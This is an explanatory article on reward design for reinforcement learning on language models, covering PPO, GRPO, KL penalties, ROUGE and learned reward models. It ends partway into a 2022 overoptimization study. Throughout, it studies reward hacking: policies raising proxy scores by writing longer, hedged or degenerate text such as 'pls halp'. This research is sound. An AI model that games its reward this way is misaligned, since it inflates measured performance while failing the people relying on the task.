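# Reward design for reinforcement learning on language models: similarity scores, learned reward models and exact-match checks

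## How a reward trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Pre-training adjusts the network until it predicts ordinary text well. The pre-trained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to do this. The model writes answers, a program or another network scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

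That number is the reward. In older research on reinforcement learning, the reward usually came with the problem, such as the score in a game or whether a simulated robot stayed upright. Answers in plain language come without a score. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that whoever trains a language model with a learned reward also controls that reward, which gives the designer much more flexibility. This control also creates the central difficulty, because people want answers that are correct, clear or useful, and no formula measures those qualities directly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between a true reward, which nobody can compute, and a proxy reward, which the developer can compute and which training raises. Reward hacking occurs when a model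 raises the proxy without doing any better at the intended task.

Some proxies give nearly every answer partial credit, while others give credit only to answers that pass a strict test. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from, but also more ways to raise its score without improving its answers. Tracing how an answer's score changes the model helps explain why.

### From a score to an update

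Researchers call the model being trained the policy and write it π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for its adjustable weights. Given a prompt x, the policy samples an answer y. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. The reward r(x, y) is usually a single score for the complete answer. Training adjusts θ to maximize the average reward over the training prompts and the policy's answers to them.

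Ordinary neural-network training would work out how the score changes as each weight changes, and then move the weights uphill. That fails here, because the reward offers no slope to follow. A check that returns 1 or 0 for a finished text stays the same when a weight moves by a hair. Policy-gradient methods get around this by differentiating the policy's probabilities instead. The average reward is a sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. Put together, these two facts mean that the slope of the average reward is also an average over the policy's own answers, and a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. The resulting update fits on one line:

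$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights in to make answer y more likely. The factor A, called the advantage, is a single number. The weights move in the gradient's direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of A scales the step.

The reward enters this formula only through A, and it doesn't identify which parts of an answer earned the score. If an answer scores well, training makes all of it more likely, including the correct step in the middle, the polite opening and the length. Over many samples, the effects of irrelevant features should cancel out if those features are uncorrelated with the score. But if longer answers score higher on average, the policy learns to write longer answers.

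The simplest choice for A would be the reward itself, which works on average but is very noisy. Suppose a scorer gives every answer between 7 and 9 points. Every sampled answer then gets a strong push upward, including the poor ones, and the useful difference of two points is small next to the seven points they all share. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt, reduces this noise. The result is the advantage, which measures how much better the answer scored than expected. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the update as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored, because probabilities must add up to one and an equal push on every answer therefore averages out to zero. Lambert notes that the noise is worse with sparse rewards, which are zero for most answers, because the scores jump between 0 and 1 instead of clustering.

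The common algorithms share this core and differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward and how they keep the policy from changing too fast.

### PPO: clipped steps and a value network

Drawing answers from a large model takes time, so developers like to make several updates on one batch before they sample again. With the plain policy gradient that is risky. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that repeated steps on the same samples often cause "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO, compares the probability that the policy now gives a token with the probability it gave that token when it wrote the answer. The ratio of the two, ρ, starts at 1 and drifts as the weights change. For each token PPO maximizes

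$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε.

If the policy drew a token with probability 0.10 in an answer with a positive advantage, training raises that probability, and the objective grows with it until the probability reaches 0.12. Above 0.12, the clipped term is the smaller of the two. It doesn't change with the weights, so its gradient is zero and the token gets no further push from this batch. If the answer has a negative advantage, training lowers the probability, and the push stops below 0.08. Clipping only limits changes in the direction the advantage favors. If updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token from a good answer to 0.05, the unclipped term is the smaller one and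 the push back up has its full strength. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move probabilities beyond the range but doesn't prevent them from leaving it.

PPO also needs an expected reward to subtract, which it gets from a value network. This second network reads the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come, and it is trained to minimize the squared error of those predictions. Because it makes a prediction at every token, each token can have its own advantage. Suppose the question is when the Second World War ended in Europe, and the expected answer is 8 May 1945. If the policy wrote "9" for the day, a good value network would lower its prediction immediately, and that token would receive most of the negative advantage. The correct "May" and "1945" after it would receive little.

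*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, raises two objections to the value network. First, the network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantially to the memory and computation needed. Second, a reward model usually scores only the last token, which may make it difficult to train a value network whose forecasts are accurate at every earlier token. A full PPO set-up with a learned reward holds four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, the reward model and the value network.

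### The KL penalty

PPO's clip restrains the policy relative to the latest batch. It does nothing about the total distance travelled, and a thousand small steps can still carry a model far from where it began. The frozen copy is there to limit that distance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, early work at OpenAI on training language models from human judgements, deducted a charge from the reward:

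$$R(x,y) \;=\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. It is largest when the policy gives high probability to text that was very unlikely under the starting model. According to Lambert, runs that go wrong often end up producing such text, including repeated passages, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

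Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's answers. It also keeps those answers close to the original language model's samples, which the reward model was trained on, because the reward model may misjudge text that is very different. In their writing tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the penalty at each token to mitigate over-optimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score while true quality falls.

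The argument about the reward model's valid range is much weaker when the reward comes from a check on the final answer, because a sum is right or wrong however oddly the working reads. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved to checkable rewards, and that many set-ups for training reasoning models omit them. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. The argument for keeping the text readable still applies, because a check on the final answer does not assess the working.

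### GRPO: the group average as baseline

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a way to do without the value network. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, draws a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the average score of the group as the expected reward. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (the typical distance of a score from the mean). The rest resembles PPO, with the same ratio and the same clip. GRPO averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. It puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective and leaves the reward alone, so the penalty does not complicate the calculation of the advantage. For its own training run *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers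 per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

The drawback of this saving is that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the policy writes "9 May 1945" and scores badly, "May" and "1945" are penalized as much as "9", even if only the day is wrong. Only other samples that contain the same month and year and score well can undo that.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that if p is the share of correct answers in the group, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). In a group of 64 with 32 correct answers, these are +1 and −1. Correct answers are reinforced much more strongly when they are rare, so a single correct answer out of 64 gets about +7.9, while the others get about −0.13 each.

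Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. According to Lambert, Liu and colleagues proposed dropping the division in 2025 because it favors questions that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With the division, the average size of an advantage in a group of 64 answers is about four times as large when half the answers succeed as when only one does. Without it, the average is about sixteen times as large. Lambert notes the drawback that dropping the division gives less weight to hard questions the policy has only just begun to solve, which may provide the most valuable signal.

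The division has another consequence, which matters for graded scores. Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. Four answers with scores of 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81 get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, exactly as if the scores had been 0, 0, 1 and 1. GRPO responds to the order and relative spacing of the scores within the group, and it will magnify a difference of one hundredth into a full-sized update even if that hundredth is an accident of wording. (If all the scores are equal there is nothing to magnify, and the group teaches nothing.)

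### Three families of reward

PPO and GRPO can train on any numerical reward, whether or not it makes sense. In practice, most rewards come from similarity scores, learned reward models or exact-match checks.

An exact-match reward is 1 if the output, or the final answer within it, equals a known reference answer under a fixed rule, and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, a model has to add up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts the result in a marked box. A short program extracts the contents of the box, and the reward is 1 if they are 77. The reasoning before the box does not affect the score. Exact match is the simplest case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check of the result. The program or model that checks the result is the verifier. A verifier does not always need a reference answer. For computer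 code, it can run a set of tests, which many different programs may pass.

Exact match leaves little to exploit, because making a wrong answer longer or more confident does not make it match the reference answer. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the fixed rule that determines which differences in form count as errors. This is easy for whole numbers but much harder for names, dates and sentences, and a correct answer in a form that the rule does not cover gets a 0.

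A similarity reward also uses a reference, but depends on how close the output is to it. Older measures count shared words. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one family of these, ROUGE, which counts the single words or word pairs that two texts share, or finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. BERTScore instead compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent each word in its context, so a synonym can earn credit. These scores take little compute and give some credit to a partly correct answer. But closeness to a reference is only a proxy for quality, and Li and colleagues note that such scores agree poorly with human preferences on long texts.

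A reward model needs no reference when it scores an answer. It is a neural network trained on judgements of other answers, and the usual judgements are comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons (in their case, the best of four texts) because people found it hard to give consistent ratings on an absolute scale. To turn choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ as a function of the difference between their scores:

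$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores mean a probability of one half. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training starts from a language model, fits it with a small output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing −log P for each pair, with the preferred answer as y₁. A pair that the network ranks the wrong way round by a wide margin costs a lot, and a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin costs almost nothing. Only differences matter: adding ten points to every score changes none of the probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their scores to an average of zero and a variance of one on texts from the starting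 model. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on pairs of this kind without a separate reward model.)

Reward models extend reinforcement learning to tasks for which nobody can write a rule or a reference answer, such as giving a clear explanation. They also learn the habits of the people who compared the answers. If those people tended to choose the longer answer, a reward model that scores longer answers higher will fit the data well, and the policy will learn to write longer answers. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that learned reward models and checks against reference answers are both limited by their reliance on human annotation, of preferences and correct answers respectively.

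### One question, two scores

The choice between strict and graded scores matters even for a three-word answer. Suppose the reference answer to the question about the end of the war is "8 May 1945" and the policy writes four answers: "8 May 1945", "May 8th 1945", "9 May 1945" and "no idea". The first two are correct, the third gives the wrong day, and the fourth gives no date.

Exact match compares the strings of characters. The similarity score in this example is shared-word F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

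$$F_1=\frac{2\times \text{precision}\times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

"May 8th 1945" shares "May" and "1945" with the reference, but "8th" and "8" are different words to a program that compares them letter by letter. Precision and recall are both two thirds, and so is F1. "9 May 1945" also shares "May" and "1945", and gets the same score. GRPO then turns the rewards into these advantages:

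| Sampled answer | Exact match | Advantage | Shared-word F1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 1945 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.15 |
| May 8th 1945 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.23 |
| 9 May 1945 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.67 | +0.23 |
| no idea | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.61 |

For exact match, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. For F1, they are 0.58 and 0.36. Both standard deviations use the number of answers as the divisor, as *When Right Meets Wrong* does. The formula in *SPPO* (2026) divides by one fewer, which makes little difference in a large group but changes the exact-match advantages in this group of four to +1.5 and −0.5. The signs and the ranking stay the same.

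Training with exact match makes the reference form more likely, but it makes the correct paraphrase "May 8th 1945" less likely, by the same amount as the wrong date and the refusal to guess. An easy partial fix is to convert every date to a standard format before comparing, so that both correct answers are accepted. But this works only for dates, and the next question may ask for a person's name or the cause of an event. Exact match also depends on the policy happening to write the reference form. If it had not, all four rewards would have been 0, and training would not have corrected the wrong date or the refusal.

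Shared-word F1 avoids the unfairness to the paraphrase and separates an attempt from "no idea", but it gives the wrong date the same reward as the correct paraphrase. Both get a positive advantage, so the update makes "9 May 1945" more likely. The advantage is positive partly because "no idea" lowers the group mean. If a second "8 May 1945" replaces "no idea", the mean rises to 0.83 and the advantages of the wrong date and the paraphrase both drop to −1. GRPO gives the two answers the same advantage in either group because their rewards are equal, and a larger group or a different clipping range would not change that. The policy can even get a higher reward than the correct paraphrase by hedging. The answer "8 9 May 1945", which names both days, has a precision of three quarters and a recall of one, for an F1 of 0.86.

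## Summarizers trained on word overlap and then on a learned reward model

Since the early 2000s, researchers have scored machine translation and summarization systems by how many words their output shares with human-written references. In the mid-2010s, they began training neural networks directly to raise those scores, and found that a model's summaries can get worse as its score goes up. By 2020, a team at OpenAI was training summarizers on a learned reward model instead, and found that summaries could also get worse as the reward model's score rose.

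### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which researchers at IBM devised for translation, counts n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it takes the precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (Repeating a word doesn't help, because each match counts only as often as it occurs in the reference.) The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty B:

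$$\mathrm{BLEU}=B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad B=\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get high precision by writing only the few words most likely to appear in the reference.

ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries, originally measured recall. ROUGE-1 computes recall over single words and ROUGE-2 over word pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Many papers report F1 instead of recall, and they usually multiply BLEU and ROUGE scores by 100.

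Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new bridge on Monday". The false sentence "the council rejected the new bridge on Monday" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.88, a ROUGE-2 recall of 0.71 and a BLEU score of 0.59. The correct paraphrase "councillors voted for the bridge on Monday" gets 0.50, 0.29 and 0 on the same measures. Its BLEU score is zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where many such errors average out, but a reward has to score one output at a time.

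### Training on the metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook (2015) had two reasons to train on these metrics directly. First, ordinary supervised training teaches a model to predict each word of the reference from the reference words before it, but in use the model has to continue from its own words. One early mistake puts it in a position it never saw in training, and further mistakes follow. The researchers called this exposure bias. Second, supervised training scores one word at a time, while the field judged finished texts by BLEU or ROUGE. Neither metric has a usable gradient, but a policy-gradient method doesn't need one, and it also trains the model on its own output.

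Reinforcement learning was not enough on its own, however. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines, and a model with random weights will almost never write one that earns any reward. Ranzato and colleagues could not get such a run to converge in a reasonable time, so they began with supervised training. On one of their data sets, this lowered the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, from about 10,000, close to the size of the vocabulary, to 50.

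Even then they introduced the reward gradually. At first they applied the policy gradient only to the last two or three words of each text and continued supervised training on the rest. They then extended the policy gradient backward a few words at a time until it covered the whole text.

The method raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. But the headline model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU score of only 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the supervised model and 9.32 for the model trained on BLEU. Both metrics count words shared with the same reference, so if the ROUGE-trained headlines had been better overall, both scores should have risen. BLEU may have fallen because the ROUGE-2 reward measured only recall and did not penalize extra words.

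### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

A headline of about ten words gives a model few chances to make mistakes. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) worked with CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries run to about 50 tokens, and asked people to read the results. Their reward was ROUGE-L, and their baseline was the score of the summary the model writes when it always picks the most likely word. A sampled summary therefore became more likely only if it scored higher than this baseline.

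They compared three versions of the model. One had only supervised training, and one continued from there on the ROUGE reward alone. The third minimized a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{mixed}}=\gamma\,L_{\text{RL}}+(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{supervised}}$$

Five people rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
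|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores was the worst on both human ratings. Its most common fault was broken sentences towards the end of a summary. One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had been unable to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The model's summary opens with two good sentences, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It also wrongly places Button ahead of Nico Rosberg in that race. This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary and 44.00 for the mixed model's.

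The formula for F1 suggests why the fragments appear. If an output of c words shares m words with a reference of r words, F1 equals 2m/(c + r). Adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than m/(c + r), which is half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, any word with more than a 20% chance of appearing in the reference raises the expected score, whether or not it completes a sentence. For ROUGE-L, this threshold is only approximate because matches must also come in the right order. ROUGE-2 was an even worse reward. Paulus and colleagues found that training with it produced summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

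The mixed objective worked because its supervised part is an ordinary language-modeling loss, which makes fluent text likely. This loss acts much like the KL penalty, but it pulls the policy towards the human references instead of its own starting point. The reward loss had a weight γ of 0.9984, but the two losses differ greatly in size, so this doesn't mean that the supervised part hardly mattered. The mixed model scored about 0.3 points higher than the supervised one on each rating, with no margin of error given, so the evidence that the ROUGE reward improved the summaries is much weaker than the evidence that mixing prevents the damage.

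Other researchers soon took readability into account. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the mixed loss in all its reinforcement learning runs to keep the summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the pure ROUGE model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were so hard to read.

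### A constant reward with the same gain

Results in translation raised doubt about whether the reward had any effect. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English model with BLEU as the reward, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

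A constant reward carries no information, and on average it should leave the policy unchanged. But most individual updates favor the word that is already likelier. Suppose the model gives "house" a probability of 0.8 and "home" 0.2, and either word earns a reward of 1 with no baseline subtracted. The update raises the score of the drawn word in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the other word's score by the same amount. Drawing "house" therefore widens the gap between the two scores by 0.4 units, and drawing "home" narrows it by 1.6. Since "house" is drawn four times as often, the two effects cancel on average. In training a translation model, however, the same sentence beginning rarely occurs more than a handful of times, so most predictions get only the update that favors the likelier word.

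Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their translation run with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Sharper probabilities can improve a score by themselves because the model draws fewer unlikely words. They also found that learning stopped when they subtracted a baseline that brought the expected reward to zero, as would be expected if the gain came from raising the probability of all sampled translations alike rather than from the information in the reward.

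Simulations supported a more pessimistic claim, that reinforcement learning mostly improves what the model could nearly do already. The researchers took real next-word probabilities, named one word as the correct one and gave it twice the reward of its closest rivals. That word became the most likely within 100,000 updates only if it had started as the second most likely. If it had started below fourth, its probability barely changed in a million updates. When the real translation model's first choice was not the reference word, the reference word was outside its top three about half the time.

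Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the experiment had left the model almost nothing to learn, because the reward came from the same data as the earlier training. When they tried a similar set-up, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point. They then took a model trained on one collection of texts and used BLEU rewards to adapt it to subtitles of talks. Plain policy gradient raised its score from 20.35 to 22.62, or to 24.86 with a baseline and slightly less varied sampling. A method that compares five sampled translations of each sentence with one another, much as GRPO later did, reached 27.08. The constant reward sharpened the probabilities more than any of these methods, but it made the translations worse at the usual learning rate and gained an average of only 0.09 at a tenth of that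 rate.

The reply convincingly shows that peakiness cannot explain every gain. But it doesn't show that the small gains on familiar data came from the reward, since Choshen and colleagues had found that a constant reward worked just as well there. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned from its reward. The same doubt arose again years later, when random rewards improved models' results in mathematics.

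### Learning the reward from comparisons

At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarizers on a learned reward model rather than on similarity to a reference, building on what Ziegler and colleagues had tried the year before. They also found that the references themselves could be unreliable. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, hired judges gave the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Part of the gap was due to length, but the opening sentences still scored higher, at 5.68, after adjusting for it. The team examined 20 cases where the judges strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. A model with a perfect ROUGE score on this data would reproduce those faults.

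The team used Reddit posts instead, many of them requests for relationship advice, which came with short summaries by the posters. The judges saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from the posters, supervised models and successive versions of the policy, so the reward model also learned from the kind of text it would later score. The data set has 64,832 comparisons. On a sample of them, the judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even a model that perfectly predicted one person's choices would often be wrong about another's.

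The team started the reward model from a supervised summarizer, trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, and shifted its scores so that the reference summaries that posters had written averaged zero. They then used PPO to train the policy on this score minus a KL penalty with β = 0.05. The value network started as a copy of the reward model. The PPO stage needed posts but no reference summaries.

Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the authors' summaries 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter version did better still, and its summaries received the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the authors' summaries.

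The trained models also wrote longer summaries, and longer summaries cover more. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the judges' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This lowered the larger model's win rate against the human-written summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

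The reward model had learned to favor length too. The team had people edit summaries to improve them, then had other people and the reward model compare each edited version with the original. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, matching the human judges, but only 66% of the time when the edit shortened it, compared with 76% for the humans. The smaller reward model had also learned from advice posts to favor summaries that ask for advice. The team added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries from a part of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and the smaller model scored the original above the altered version only 34% of the time.

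### Too much of a learned reward

None of these biases ruined the final policy, because the KL penalty kept it fairly close to the supervised model. To find out what happens further away, the team trained a series of policies on an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker penalties. At first the judges liked the summaries better as the reward rose. Then their approval fell while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising, and in the end higher scores went with worse summaries. (OpenAI researchers later measured this curve in detail.)

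The summaries from the far end of the series still relate to the posts, but they are barely English. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The other samples use similar vocabulary. They usually describe somebody "stubbornly" doing something "despite" a compromise, or something "negatively effecting" something else, and they end with "pls" or "pls halp". The ending looks like an exaggerated form of the bias towards asking for advice, although the researchers did not trace its origin.

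This policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model. For a 48-token summary, that means each token was typically about 180 times as likely as under the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 18, or a factor of about 1.5 per token.

Both ROUGE and the reward model thus became unreliable guides to quality when optimized heavily. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to compare how far each could be optimized before this happened. In this method, a supervised model writes N summaries and a scorer picks the best. It needs no further training and depends only on how the scorer ranks the summaries, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. With N as high as 2,048, summary quality peaked earlier with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level. This happened even though ROUGE compared each candidate with the author's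 own summary, which the reward models weren't given.

ROUGE also predicted human preferences less accurately as the summaries improved. The summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one people preferred about 57% of the time when both came from a supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, when both came from the policy trained on human feedback. On pairs from that policy, the larger reward model was still right 62% of the time. The policies that people preferred had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, so a researcher who relied on ROUGE would have chosen the system people liked less.

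Paulus and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their broken sentences might have come from unrestrained training more than from ROUGE. The best-of-N test helps separate these explanations because it stays close to the supervised model, with a KL divergence of at most about 6.6 for N = 2,048. Even there, optimizing ROUGE improved quality much less than optimizing the learned reward model did. Both explanations are probably right. ROUGE is a poor guide to quality even near the supervised model, and any imperfect score becomes dangerous to optimize when nothing limits how far the policy can move from that model.

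Collecting the comparisons for the learned reward took thousands of hours of paid work, and training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. The people who judged the final summaries had also helped create the reward. The results therefore show how well the method satisfied these judges and their instructions, not other readers, who might weigh brevity differently.

### Metrics and reward models as one kind of object

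A metric such as ROUGE and a reward model both take a text and return a number for how good it is. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that they are two versions of the same thing, and that the people who build them keep repeating each other's mistakes because they seldom read each other's papers. In a sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, less than 10% of citations were from one field to the other, though this is a rough measure based on keywords in titles and abstracts. According to Gehrmann, the OpenAI team working on summarization checked ROUGE against its preference data but not the newer metrics that compare meaning, and the later InstructGPT paper cited none of the earlier work on reinforcement learning for text generation.

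Gehrmann also ran two experiments. The first tested a small translation metric from 2022 on a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the better of two translations. The metric was more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o on translations into Chinese (86% to 80%), but much less accurate on translations from Chinese into English (59% to 77%). In the second, a metric trained to check whether a summary is supported by its source had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.50 for the best of several large language models. These results are a fair reason to include metrics in comparisons of reward models, but they don't show that metrics make good rewards, because neither experiment trained a policy.

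The summarization work did train policies, and much of it supports the argument. ROUGE and the reward model both favored longer summaries. Policies trained on either one produced text that scored well but read badly, and in both cases the remedy was to keep the policy close to ordinary language. The 2017 paper gave good reason to expect the problems that OpenAI found in 2020.

Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge, however, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The 2015 headline experiment is an early example. Training on ROUGE-2 made the ROUGE-2 score look excellent, and the loss showed up only in a score not used in training. Researchers therefore need to judge a model by some means other than the reward it was trained on, whatever the source of that reward.

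The reward model was clearly a better target than ROUGE, which fits the argument less well. It took more optimization to break, and the OpenAI team could retrain it on comparisons of the policy's latest summaries, while ROUGE's formula is fixed. But ROUGE only counts shared words, and some other metrics are learned. According to Gehrmann, metrics that compare meaning had already reduced reward hacking considerably before 2020. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model against ROUGE, length, copying and the supervised model's own probabilities, but not against a learned metric. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of its advantage came from the 64,832 human comparisons and how much came from using a neural network that could account for meaning.

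## How far a learned reward can be pushed: OpenAI's gold-reward experiment and its repeat for DPO

OpenAI's summarization team had found that summaries eventually got worse as the reward model's score rose. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers measured where the decline begins and what shifts that point. Later work found much the same pattern in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Two kinds of overfitting

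People use the word "overfitting" for two different failures. In the first, a reward model may fit its training comparisons closely but rank new answers badly. Developers can detect this by testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training. The second failure, over-optimization, can happen even when a reward model passes that test. The policy learns to write unusual answers that the reward model scores too highly. Held-back comparisons are little help in predicting this because they contain the same kind of text as the training comparisons, and the policy is moving away from such text.

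Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models can do about equally well on the usual test, accuracy on held-back comparisons, and still prefer different outputs. For each of three tasks and each model size, the Google team pre-trained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models were right 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Each also scored its own top choices much higher than the others did, as one would expect if part of every winning score is that model's own error.

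### A model in place of the judges

Finding the turning point requires measuring the true quality of answers from many policies at many stages of training, and human judgements on that scale would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and defined an answer's true quality as its score from this model.

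The researchers scored pairs of answers to the same prompt with the gold model and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They kept a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model, without using those gold scores in the optimization.

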